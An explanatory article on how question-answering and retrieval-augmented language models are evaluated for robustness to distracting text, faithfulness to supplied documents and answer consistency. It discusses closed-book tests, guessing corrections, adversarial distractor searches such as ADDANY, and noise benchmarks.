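# Evaluating question-answering models jointly on robustness, faithfulness and consistency

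## Answering questions from supplied text, and what to ask of the answers

Question answering (QA) is a task in natural language processing in which a computer system answers questions asked in ordinary language. Nearly all current systems are built on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to predict which words come next. During training, a model also learns many facts, which it can often reproduce later when given only the question. Researchers call this store of facts parametric knowledge ("memory" for short) because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

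A model's memory goes out of date once training stops, and it has gaps and errors that are hard to find and harder to correct. The usual remedy is context-based question answering, in which the model is given a text to help it answer the question. Sometimes a user supplies the text, for example by pasting in a news story. More often a search step finds it, and the method is then called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a language model to a searchable collection of documents and showed that replacing the collection updates the system's knowledge.

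A RAG system first compares the question with the documents in its collection, either by matching keywords or by turning both into lists of numbers (embeddings) that lie close together when the meanings are similar. It then places the best-matching passages next to the question, and the model writes an answer from the combined input. Shaier (2025), in *Factual Knowledge-enhanced Question Answering in Dynamic Environments*, describes several variants of these steps. The properties below all concern how the model uses a text in the last step, not whether the search found a good one.

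A lot can go right or wrong at that last step. Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGStress*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to a fairly small model (8 billion parameters), which got 42.3% of them right without documents and 98.6% with clean ones. With documents that contained factual errors it got 27%, so it would have done better with no documents at all. (The 98.6% is flattering. A language model had written the documents from the exam questions themselves, with the correct answers spelled out, and few real collections are so obliging.)

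### One question, five inputs

Take the question "Who won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature?", which Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use as an illustration. The answer is the French writer Annie Ernaux. A tester can put the question to a model with five different inputs:

| Input | What comes with the question | Desired answer |
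|---|---|---|
| Original text | A news report on Ernaux's prize | Ernaux |
| Text with a distractor | The same report, followed by a paragraph on Abdulrazak Gurnah, who won in 2021 | Ernaux |
| Conflicting text | The same report with Margaret Atwood's name in place of Ernaux's | Atwood |
| Irrelevant text | A magazine profile of a tomato grower | The same answer as with no text |
| No text | Nothing | Ernaux, if the model knows it; otherwise a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance |

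The desired answers follow *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024), the study that evaluated these properties together on the same models. A distractor is added to the text that contains the answer, whereas an irrelevant text replaces it, so the model has only its memory to use.

The last row of the table also sorts the questions into known and unknown. A question is known to a model if the model answers it correctly with no text, and unknown otherwise, so the same question can be known to one model and unknown to another.

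This scheme needs questions about the world at large, which a model might answer from memory but which the text can help with. A question such as "What did the narrator mean by that remark?" has no answer without the story, so a tester could learn nothing about the model's memory by withholding the text.

The conflicting text probably looks odd, since Atwood did not win and the table still lists her as the expected answer. But if the report named Ernaux and the model answered "Ernaux", nobody could tell whether the answer came from the report or from memory. Changing the name makes it possible to tell. The model is expected to follow the altered text because the world changes, and Shaier and colleagues hold that a relevant text should therefore always take priority over memory. Their example is a model that learned in training that Barack Obama is the current US president and later receives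 a text with different information. Such a model often cannot tell news from a mistake, so under their rule it should follow the text.

### Four properties

The definitions use M(q, c) for the answer that a model M gives to question q when supplied with text c, and M(q, ∅) for its answer to the same question without text.

Noise robustness means staying accurate when a tester adds a distractor or other irrelevant text. On the Nobel question, the model passes if it still answers "Ernaux" when the added text mentions Gurnah's prize. Over a set of questions, the measure is the difference between accuracy with c and accuracy with c + d, where d is the distractor. A small difference is good, but accuracy may still be low in both conditions.

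A model is faithful if it gives the answer that the relevant supplied text supports, even when that answer contradicts what the model learned in training. If c′ is the edited report and a′ the answer it now supports, the model is faithful on this question when M(q, c′) = a′. So "Atwood" counts as faithful and "Ernaux" does not, although Ernaux did win in 2022. The test is harder when the model has already learned the correct answer, because it then has to give the text's answer instead.

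No-context consistency means giving the same answer with an irrelevant text r as with no text: M(q, r) = M(q, ∅). Suppose a model given no text wrongly answers "Haruki Murakami". Given the profile of the tomato grower, it should still answer "Murakami", because the profile contains no evidence about the prize. A switch to another name, even the right one, would mean that the irrelevant text had influenced the model.

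Paraphrase consistency means giving the same answer to differently worded versions of one question. If q′ is "Which author received the Nobel literature prize for 2022?", a consistent model satisfies M(q′, c) = M(q, c), and a tester can check this with any of the five inputs. Accuracy is a poor guide to this property. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions, with no supplied text, for 13 models. Overall accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5%, while as many as 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong.

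Measuring noise robustness and faithfulness requires an answer key, but measuring the two kinds of consistency does not, because they compare the model's answers only with each other. A model that answered "Murakami" to every question would be perfectly consistent in both senses, however many of its answers were wrong.

### One label, several meanings

The studies apply these labels to different things, "robustness" most of all. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, uses it for agreement across paraphrases, measured by how much a model's accuracy varies over three wordings of each question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also uses it for paraphrase agreement, and reports that, on average, a model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of multiple-choice questions over six wordings. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) use it for no-context consistency in *CUB*,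 a benchmark that compares techniques for making a model rely more, or less, on supplied text. When the text is irrelevant, a model scores 1 if it repeats the answer it gave without the text and 0 if it does not.

A careful reader can translate between these clashing terms. Conflicting text is more troublesome, because the same behaviour can receive opposite labels. *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training* (2024) counts a passage with a wrong answer swapped in as one type of retrieval noise. By that standard, a model that sticks to "Ernaux" when the report names Atwood is robust to noise, but by the definition above it is unfaithful. In their test of "counterfactual robustness", Chen and colleagues likewise warn the model in the instructions that the documents may contain errors, and give it credit for pointing them out.

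Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) go furthest in this direction in *RAG-Stress*. They took questions that a model answered correctly without documents, edited one assertion in a supporting passage, and measured how often the model adopted the false answer. They call this the misleading rate, and lower is better. The rate depended heavily on the prompt. One prompt made the documents the primary source of truth even where they looked mistaken, and the other let prior knowledge override them. On trivia questions with the edited answer near the start of the passage, GPT-5.6's rate was 20.4% with the first prompt and 7.9% with the second. Averaged over fifteen systems, the gap between the two prompts was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

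Whether a rate of 20.4% is good or bad depends on how far the source deserves trust, which in turn depends on the use. As a misleading rate, it still needs to come down. As a faithfulness score for a model told to trust its documents, it would be very poor. A company whose staff maintain a current set of internal rules wants the model to follow them, while someone searching the open web has good reason to want some resistance to what the documents say. Zhou and colleagues are surely right that the documents can fully support an answer that is still false, so a high faithfulness score is good only where the texts are reliable.

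A smaller difference concerns texts that do not contain the answer. Chen and colleagues want the model to decline to answer when every document is noise, even if it could have answered from memory. No-context consistency requires only that the text make no difference to the answer. A model that answers "Ernaux" both without a text and with the text about the tomato grower is consistent, but it would fail Chen and colleagues' test.

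Research on explanations also uses the word "faithfulness", but with a different meaning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an output that is faithful to its input from a stated explanation that is faithful to the reasoning that produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the second sense and separates it from plausibility, since an explanation may persuade people and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. A model can easily be faithful in the first sense but not the second, for example if it answers "Atwood" because of the edited report and then explains that it remembered the award from its training. From here on, "faithfulness" means only faithfulness to the text. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset for training models to follow retrieved text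 that contradicts their memory, is a recent example of that usage.

From here on the four terms have only the meanings defined above, whatever label a cited work puts on its own measurements.

### Why one test is not enough

Suppose two crude policies answer the same 100 questions, 40 of which are known. The memory-only policy ignores the text. The text-copying policy searches the text for phrases of the right kind (for the Nobel question, names of people) and copies the last one. If there is no text, it answers from the same memory as the first policy.

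To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each original text contains exactly one suitable phrase, that the distractor comes at the end and contains another, and that every irrelevant text contains at least one. Suppose also that no model answers correctly by luck.

| Test, on 100 questions | Memory-only | Text-copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the original text | 40% | 100% |
| Accuracy with a distractor | 40% | 0% |
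| Faithfulness (conflicting text) | 0% | 100% |
| No-context consistency | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy with an irrelevant text | 40% | 0% |
| Accuracy with no text | 40% | 40% |

Tests that used only noise and irrelevant text would find no fault with the memory-only policy, because distractors don't lower its accuracy or change its answers. Its 40% accuracy across all 100 questions does reveal the problem. But on the 40 known questions its accuracy is 100%, so only the conflicting text reveals it there.

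The text-copying policy has the opposite profile. It gets perfect scores on an ordinary reading test and for faithfulness, even though it never checks whether the phrase it copies answers the question. Even a noise test could miss this problem if the tester put the distractor before the original text instead of after it, because the last name in the text would still be the right answer and accuracy would stay at 100%.

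Paraphrase consistency separates the two policies less clearly. The text-copying policy gives the same answer to a reworded question, as long as the new wording asks for the same kind of phrase. The memory-only policy may or may not, because what a model recalls may depend on how the question is worded.

Averaging the scores does not help either. Across accuracy with the original text, the share of that accuracy that survives a distractor, faithfulness and no-context consistency, the memory-only policy averages 60% and the text-copying policy 50%. A mediocre model that does read the text and scores 55% on all four would fall between them, and the average would not show that its faults are of a different kind. A good model has to judge whether the text bears on the question, which neither policy attempts. Such a model could score 100% on all four measures with the same memory, and would still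 get only 40% right when it had no text.

Real models lean towards one policy or the other without following it strictly, and which way they lean can depend on the test. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) swapped a name in a text so that it made London the capital of the USA but kept the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." When they instead had a language model write a coherent passage supporting a false answer, the models they tested were highly receptive to it. Testing with only one of these kinds of text would have given a misleading picture of how readily the models accept false text.

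## Finding out what a model already knows

In the example, each of the two crude policies had 40 known questions by assumption. With a real model, a tester has to find out which questions the model can answer from memory, and this is harder than it looks.

### Where the split matters

Shaier and colleagues set out seven requirements for an ideal model, lettered (a) to (g). Sorted by the text that comes with the question, they look like this:

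| What comes with the question | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Correct answer (a) | Correct answer (a) |
| Original text with a distractor | Correct answer (b) | Correct answer (b) |
| Conflicting text | The text's answer (c) | The text's answer (c) |
| Conflicting text with a distractor | The text's answer (b and c combined) | The text's answer (b and c combined) |
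| No text | Correct answer (d) | Wrong answer or "unanswerable" (f) |
| Irrelevant text | Correct answer (e) | Same answer as with no text (g) |

Only the last two rows differ between known and unknown questions. A model cannot fail (d) or (f), because its answers without text determine which questions count as known. Shaier and colleagues keep (d) to express the hope that a model will know as much as possible. Both (e) and (g) require no-context consistency, but a model that repeats its earlier answer will be right again on a known question and usually wrong again on an unknown one.

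Requirement (g) is unusual. A model violates it by answering "Murakami" with no text and then saying it doesn't know when given the tomato grower's profile, though most people would prefer the second reply. Shaier and colleagues would prefer "unanswerable" both times, and they accept a wrong answer only because the usual datasets require a model to give some answer.

The split between known and unknown questions also matters for conflicting text, even though the two entries in that row are the same. The edited text contradicts the model's memory on a known question, but on an unknown one it may not, and it can even agree with the model's mistake. If the edited report named Murakami, a model that already favoured Murakami would look faithful even if it ignored the report. So testers have to use the known questions to find out whether a model follows a text that contradicts its memory.

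### The closed-book test

The standard method is the closed-book test, which takes its name from exams without notes:

1. Remove the text and keep the question, along with the answer options if there are any.
2. Record the model's answer.
3. Compare it with the reference answer. In multiple choice the model must pick the right option. For free answers, Shaier and colleagues use exact match, which accepts only a string identical to the reference.
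4. File the question as known or unknown accordingly.
5. Run the other inputs and score the two groups separately.

The split between known and unknown questions can differ considerably between models. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the small language model BigBird answered 56.4% correctly without text, and the similar model ALBERT answered 45.3%. At least 11% of the questions therefore count as known for BigBird but unknown for ALBERT.

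The test is easy to run because it needs only one answer per question. But whether the model answers correctly doesn't reliably show whether it knows the fact.

### Lucky guesses

With four options, a model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of the questions right. Suppose that a model truly knows a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its closed-book accuracy p is then

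p = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (4p − 1)/3.

BERT, another small model, scored 52.7% on SciQ without text. That gives k = (2.108 − 1)/3, or about 37%. The remaining 15.8 percentage points are lucky guesses, and they make up 30% of the questions that the test files as known. The same calculation for some of the other closed-book scores that Shaier and colleagues report gives:

| Dataset | Model | Closed-book accuracy (p) | Truly known (k) | Lucky guesses among "known" questions |
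|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | BigBird | 56.4% | 42% | 26% |
| SciQ | BERT | 52.7% | 37% | 30% |
| SciQ | ALBERT | 45.3% | 27% | 40% |
| MedMCQA | Longformer | 32.3% | 10% | 70% |
| MedMCQA | BERT | 31.1% | 8% | 74% |
| MedMCQA | BigBird | 27.3% | 3% | 89% |
| MedMCQA | ALBERT | 22.7% | below zero | possibly all |

Longformer had the best closed-book score on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. ALBERT scored below chance, so its score is no evidence that it could answer any of them from memory. Shaier and colleagues conclude that the models can answer roughly half of SciQ and a third of MedMCQA from memory. They mention the 25% chance level and concede that guessing may have skewed their results slightly. This greatly understates the problem for MedMCQA, where most of the questions counted as known were probably guessed, making every later comparison between known and unknown questions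 less clear.

Exam designers have long known this correction as formula scoring, and *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), an analysis of scoring schemes for multiple-choice tests, cites earlier work on it under that name. It assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, which is doubtful. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) points out that the options often contain clues that let a model beat chance without knowing the answer. If g is the success rate on questions that the model does not know, the general formula is k = (p − g)/(1 − g). If a model can rule out one option in four, g is one third. The estimate of k for BERT on SciQ then falls from 37% to 29%, and the estimate for Longformer on MedMCQA falls from 10% to zero. A tempting wrong option pushes g below a quarter, which makes the simple formula underestimate k.

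Even a perfect estimate of k would show only that 30% of BERT's "known" questions are lucky guesses, not which ones. To identify the guesses, a tester can ask each question several times with the options in a different order and count it as known only if the model is right every time. A random guesser passes three rounds once in 64 attempts. For Longformer on MedMCQA, three rounds would shrink the group of known questions from 32% to about 11% and the share of guesses in it from 70% to about 13%. This works only if the guesses are independent, and a model biased toward the wording of one option will pick that option regardless of the order.

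### Free answers and the opposite error

When a model has to write its own answer, lucky guesses are much rarer, and the closed-book test instead underestimates what the model knows. Shaier and colleagues tested models without the text on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, two collections of questions about Wikipedia passages. The highest score was 8.7%, by GPT-4 on SQuAD, while GPT-3.5 got 0.3%.

Under exact match, GPT-3.5 correctly answered only three in a thousand questions about Wikipedia articles. This probably understates what the model knew, since exact match rejects "The winner was Annie Ernaux" if the reference answer is "Annie Ernaux". Even when given the original text, GPT-3.5 scored only 0.4% on SQuAD, which reflects the scoring more than the model. Shaier and colleagues report that two annotators read 100 of its responses and judged far more of them to answer the question than exact match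 had accepted.

The choice of questions matters too. Many SQuAD questions make little sense without their passage, because the people who wrote them were looking at it. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, three published T5 models already trained on that dataset answered 11.9 to 18.2% of the questions correctly without a passage. These scores are still low, but the models were small and old.

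Scores on a very small group of known questions are also nearly meaningless. Shaier and colleagues acknowledge that their free-answer models had too few known questions for firm conclusions about the split.

### Asking many times

A single answer depends on the wording of the prompt and, with most settings, on chance. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore collected 170 answers to each question. They wrote ten prompts, each with a different random set of four example questions and answers. With each prompt they took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 16 answers with some randomness in the choice of words. They then sorted the questions into four grades:

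| Grade | Rule | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The greedy answer is right with all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The greedy answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The greedy answer is never right, but at least one random answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the answers is right | 36% |

The shares are for Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions generated from the database Wikidata. In an ordinary closed-book test with one prompt and a greedy answer, questions in the top grade would count as known and those in the bottom two as unknown. MaybeKnown questions could count as either, depending on which examples the prompt contained. For one of these, "What is the capital of Toledo District?", the model's answer varied between Belmopan and the correct Punta Gorda.

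The grades do seem to reflect what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further on other questions and then tested it. When its overall performance peaked during training, it correctly answered at least 95% of HighlyKnown questions, 53 to 70% of MaybeKnown ones, 6 to 14% of WeaklyKnown ones and under 2% of Unknown ones, depending on the training data. However, a single correct answer in 170 attempts is enough to move a question from Unknown to WeaklyKnown, and the model can get that by guessing. For example, one WeaklyKnown question asks for Scott McGrew's occupation, and a model that guesses different occupations will eventually answer "journalist". The method also takes a lot of compute, with more than 15 million model runs for the full dataset, and the experiments covered only one model.

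According to *KScope* (2025), earlier studies of conflicting text usually treated a single sampled response as the model's memory. *KScope* instead uses a series of statistical tests to assign each question one of five knowledge statuses. Relying on one response is also a problem for requirement (g). If a model gives a different wrong answer each time someone asks, it has no settled answer to repeat, and a change after an irrelevant text may be due to chance.

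### Stored but out of reach

Even heavy sampling can miss some of what a model knows. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) instead defines knowledge by ranking answers. It pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and computes the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the probabilities the model assigns to an answer or from a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states. The researchers drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

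Such a question surely doesn't count as known when the goal is to predict what the model will answer without text. It is less clear whether it counts as known in a test with conflicting text, because a fact that never appears in the model's answers might still affect how readily the model accepts a contradiction.

The gap between storage and recall is also large in much stronger models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight answers to each question. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the source article up to just before the answer and had it complete the sentence or, in a separate task, answer a question. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers are right in at least one of the two tasks. To count as known, it must pass the same threshold on each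 of four ordinary questions asked without the article. Two of these ask in the direction of the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26 to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason at length before answering, the failures fell to 11 or 12%. Calderon and colleagues combine the results into five profiles:

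- encoded and recalled directly
- encoded and recalled only with reasoning
- encoded but not recalled
- neither encoded nor recalled
- not encoded, but answered correctly with reasoning, perhaps by inference from other facts

For the known/unknown split, this means that an "unknown" question no longer implies that the model hasn't stored the fact. The strongest models usually have, at least if the fact comes from Wikipedia. It also means that a tester has to keep the reasoning setting fixed. If a model answers without reasoning in the closed-book test but with reasoning once it has a text, some of the difference will come from the reasoning. Full profiling costs about $500 for a frontier model, which is affordable for a benchmark but much more than getting one answer per question.

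### One set of facts for every model

A model may also get an answer right by using a shortcut. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace, or it may only link Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. The researchers looked at 1,209 facts that earlier research had treated as known to GPT-2 XL because the model completed them correctly. They judged that the model probably used shortcuts for 510 of these, and that another 365 concerned subjects too obscure for it to have memorised.

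Their own, stricter procedure requires a completion to appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five rewordings of the prompt. The completion must also be correct, match none of several known shortcuts, such as a name that suggests a nationality, and concern a subject with enough Wikipedia page views to make memorisation likely. Only 191 facts met these criteria for GPT-2 XL.

Hagström and colleagues followed this approach when they built part of their benchmark CUB, but they applied it to only one reference model. They selected facts that the open model Pythia 6.9B had memorised, and reasoned that other models, most of them newer or larger, would probably have memorised them too. When they checked this without any accompanying text, Pythia completed 99.6% of the facts correctly, GPT-4.1 97.7%, and GPT-2 XL, the weakest of the eleven models, 71.8%.

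A shared set of facts allows a fairer comparison between models than separate splits. If each model has its own known questions, a model that knows more will also have more obscure facts in its known group, so a difference in faithfulness between two models may come from their questions. CUB avoids this by testing every model on the same facts. However, some of these facts are unknown to some models (28% for GPT-2 XL), and the set leans towards easy facts, with 80% about which country a city is the capital of.

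The check also shows how much the format of a question can matter. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 completed 78.0% of the facts correctly, barely more than the 1.5-billion version, which completed 77.0%. After the larger model was trained to follow instructions and given a short instruction in the prompt, it got 94.5%. This training is unlikely to have taught it the capitals of the world. The plain version had probably stored most of them too, but continued the sentence with something other than the capital.

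## Measuring robustness to noise

How much accuracy a model loses in a noise test depends heavily on what the tester adds to the original text.

### Kinds of noise

| Noise | Example, added to the report on Ernaux's prize | How testers make it |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | "under seven grain the of" | Draw words or characters at random |
| Random passage | The profile of the tomato grower | Take a text that belongs to another question |
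| Same-topic passage without the answer | The paragraph on Gurnah, who won in 2021 | Take a high-ranking search result that lacks the answer, or have a language model write one |
| Searched-for distractor | "prize literature who month 2022 won the which" | Try many wordings and keep the one that hurts the model most |

The rows run roughly from mild to severe. A same-topic passage is usually harder to dismiss than a random one, because it shares words with the question and often contains a phrase of the kind the question asks for. Researchers call such a passage a hard negative, a term from the training of search systems. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test that surrounds the relevant document with whole distracting documents, therefore separates same-topic noise from random noise. It also cites earlier research in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

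To compare types of noise fairly, testers must hold everything else fixed. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) did this by changing only one document in a set of passages that contained enough information to answer the question, and accuracy fell consistently. Documents that negate the correct statement are a special case because they repeat all the right names, so a model can give the right answer even if it missed the negation.

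### ADDANY, step by step

Jia and Liang (2017) used both severe kinds of noise in an early and influential set of tests, reported in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added a distractor to the end of SQuAD paragraphs and left the question and the correct answer unchanged.

The ADDSENT method writes a sentence that resembles the question. For example, it turns "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers correct the grammar, producing up to five versions, and the method keeps the one that leads the model to its worst answer. A milder variant, ADDONESENT, picks a version at random, so every model gets the same sentence.

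ADDANY drops the requirement of grammar and searches for any ten words that do harm. It scores answers with F1, which gives partial credit for shared words: twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in the two answers. "Annie Ernaux of France" scores 4/6, or 0.67, against "Annie Ernaux". The search works like this:

1. Draw ten words at random from the 1,000 most common English words.
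2. Choose one of the ten positions and collect candidates for it: 20 more random common words and every word in the question.
3. Put each candidate in that position in turn, add the ten words to the paragraph, and get the model's probabilities for all possible answers.
4. Compute the expected F1, which is each answer's F1 multiplied by its probability, summed over the answers. Keep the candidate that makes this lowest.
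5. Repeat for the other positions, in random order. That completes one round.
6. Stop as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of zero. After three rounds without success, start four more random sequences and search all five in parallel, up to six rounds in total.

The expected F1 guides the search better than the F1 of the top answer. If a candidate cuts the probability of "Annie Ernaux" from 0.9 to 0.6, the top answer stays the same but the expected F1 falls, which shows that the search is getting closer. The search takes a lot of computing. A ten-word question gives 30 candidates for each of ten positions, or 300 model runs per round, and a search that continues to the last round needs about 5,400 runs for one question.

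Four models of the time had a mean F1 of 75.7 without a distractor. This fell to 46.1 when the search could use only common words and none from the question, to 31.3 with ADDSENT and to 6.7 with ADDANY. People did much better, at least with the grammatical sentences. Their F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with ADDONESENT.

Real document collections don't contain gibberish like ADDANY's. Shaier and colleagues also cite an objection that models can easily learn to recognise and ignore such unnatural text. ADDANY therefore underestimates robustness to ordinary noise in models that have never seen such text, and may overestimate it in models trained on it.

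### Distractors made to measure

Shaier and colleagues used ADDANY for their own noise tests but had to change step 4. The models of 2017 chose a stretch of the paragraph as their answer, so there was a finite list of answers to score. A multiple-choice model chooses among options instead, and a model that writes freely can produce endlessly many answers. The two new objectives are:

- **Multiple choice:** keep the word that makes the probability of the correct option lowest.
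- **Free answers:** keep the word that makes the perplexity of the correct answer highest. Perplexity measures how unexpected a string is to the model. For an answer of n tokens (words or pieces of words) with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

The multiple-choice objective is much more closely tied to the score. With four options, the correct one can't be the most likely once its probability is below 25%, since the other three then share more than 75%. In free writing, an answer with a probability of 20% may still be the most likely, because the other 80% can be spread over thousands of strings. The search can therefore lower the probability of the correct answer in free writing without changing the answer the model gives.

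The scores fit this explanation. DistilBERT, a small multiple-choice model, fell from 97.4% to 4.0% on the SciQ questions it knew. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the distractors were steering it towards wrong options, not just confusing it. T5-small, which writes its answers, fell only from 72.6% to 68.9% on unknown SQuAD questions. T5-base improved from 27.2% to 37.7% on unknown AdversarialQA questions, even though the distractors were meant to lower its score. Shaier and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker search may explain why the free-answer models look more robust.

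Comparisons within one format also have a problem, because each model gets its own distractors. Jia and Liang measured how well distractors carried over from one model to another. Distractors tuned to the single version of the BiDAF model cut its F1 to 4.8 but left another model, Match-LSTM, at 58.4. Those tuned to Match-LSTM cut its F1 to 7.6 but left BiDAF at 57.1. A low score with tuned distractors therefore shows that the search found a weakness in that model, not that the model would do worse than its rivals on the same noisy text.

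Tuning also requires access to the model's probabilities. Shaier and colleagues did not have this access for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the two strongest models in their study have no noise scores.

### Three ways to score the damage

Let A₀ be a model's accuracy with the original text and A₁ its accuracy with noise. Studies report one or more of the following:

- accuracy under noise: A₁
- absolute drop: A₀ − A₁, in percentage points
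- relative drop: (A₀ − A₁)/A₀, the share of the original accuracy that is lost

These can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The example comes from Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, who gave reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before answering) problems with and without hard negatives:

| Model | No distractor | Hard negatives | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
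|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 48.0 | 29.8 points | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 6.3 | 26.1 points | 80.6% |

Gemini is less robust than the small DeepSeek model by absolute drop, because it lost more points, but far more robust by relative drop. The DeepSeek model's original score was only 32.4 points, so its absolute drop could not exceed that. Relative drop removes this limit, but it can make a trivial loss look large when the original score is low. Someone choosing a system will mostly care about accuracy under noise, which is much higher for Gemini.

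Multiple-choice tests need a further correction because a model can get some answers right by guessing. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 40% to 30%, the relative drop is 25%. But guessing alone would give 25% accuracy, so the model has fallen from 15 points above chance to 5, a drop of two thirds.

### Reasoning models and distractors

The figures in the table come from NoisyBench, which Lee and colleagues built from eleven existing datasets. These cover answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (including a test of social bias) and the use of software tools. Each of the 2,766 problems comes in four versions: without a distractor, with random documents, with random chat history, and with a hard negative. The hard negatives for the retrieval tasks came with the datasets. Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the others, and a filter removed any of these that changed the correct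 answer or gave it away.

They tested seven models and reported drops of up to 80%. That figure belongs to the small DeepSeek model, and it owes a lot to the way they averaged. They used the harmonic mean, in which one very low score pulls down the whole average. The model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that test, the harmonic mean would have fallen by 51% instead of 80.6%, and the ordinary mean of all eleven scores falls by 45%. (With ordinary means, the two measures of drop still rank this model and Gemini in opposite orders.)

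The results for single datasets are more informative. On MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine several retrieved documents, three large models reacted quite differently:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 |

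Random material had little effect on Gemini, which performed much worse with hard negatives, while DeepSeek-R1 performed worst with random documents. The order from mild to severe is therefore only a tendency, and a benchmark with a single kind of noise could make either model look robust.

Studies also need to distinguish between types of noise when they discuss their results. Lee and colleagues argue that random distractors alone can make models misbehave, and they cite Gemini's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the test of social bias. In their results, however, Gemini scored 60.5 with hard negatives and 90.0 with random documents. Their claim does have some support from another alignment test, where random chat history cut Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

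To study similarity, they sorted question-distractor pairs into five groups by how close their embeddings were. Accuracy fell and the models' chains of reasoning grew longer from the least similar group to the most similar. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, which suggests that the models used the extra reasoning to work out whether the similar text was relevant. However, the groups mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar group presumably contains mostly hard negatives, so some of the effect may come from other features of those texts.

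Lee and colleagues raised the number of distractors per question from zero to ten, using hard negatives, and measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy rose steadily as distractors were added, so uncertainty grew, but entropy doesn't measure how many more answers were wrong.

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) addresses accuracy directly, with a formula for looking up one record among N similar ones:

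A(N) ≈ a₀ + (1 − a₀)qᴺ

Here a₀ is the accuracy of guessing, and q can be read as the chance that the model resists any one distractor. With q = 0.95 and a₀ = 0.1, accuracy would be 96% with one distractor, 64% with ten and 17% with fifty. In a test on an artificial lookup task, GPT-4o's accuracy declined as the number of distractors grew. This supports the predicted decline more than the exact curve, which treats the distractors as independent.

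### Which remedies worked

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies on three open models. They changed the prompt, trained the models on worked examples that contained distractors (supervised fine-tuning), and used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and gets a reward for good ones. One version rewarded only a correct final answer. Another, called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the useful information in a marked part of its reasoning. The average scores with hard negatives were:

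| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer, plus RARE | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Prompting did little for the two Qwen models, and supervised fine-tuning made them considerably worse. Methods that automatically rewrite the prompt or build up notes for the model did not help noticeably either. RARE did best on all three models, but its lead over the simpler reward was only about two points, and the largest model gained less than three points in all. (One larger gain seems to be a slip. With random documents, Qwen3-4B supposedly rose from 35.7 to 55.5 with RARE, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores listed is 44.6.)

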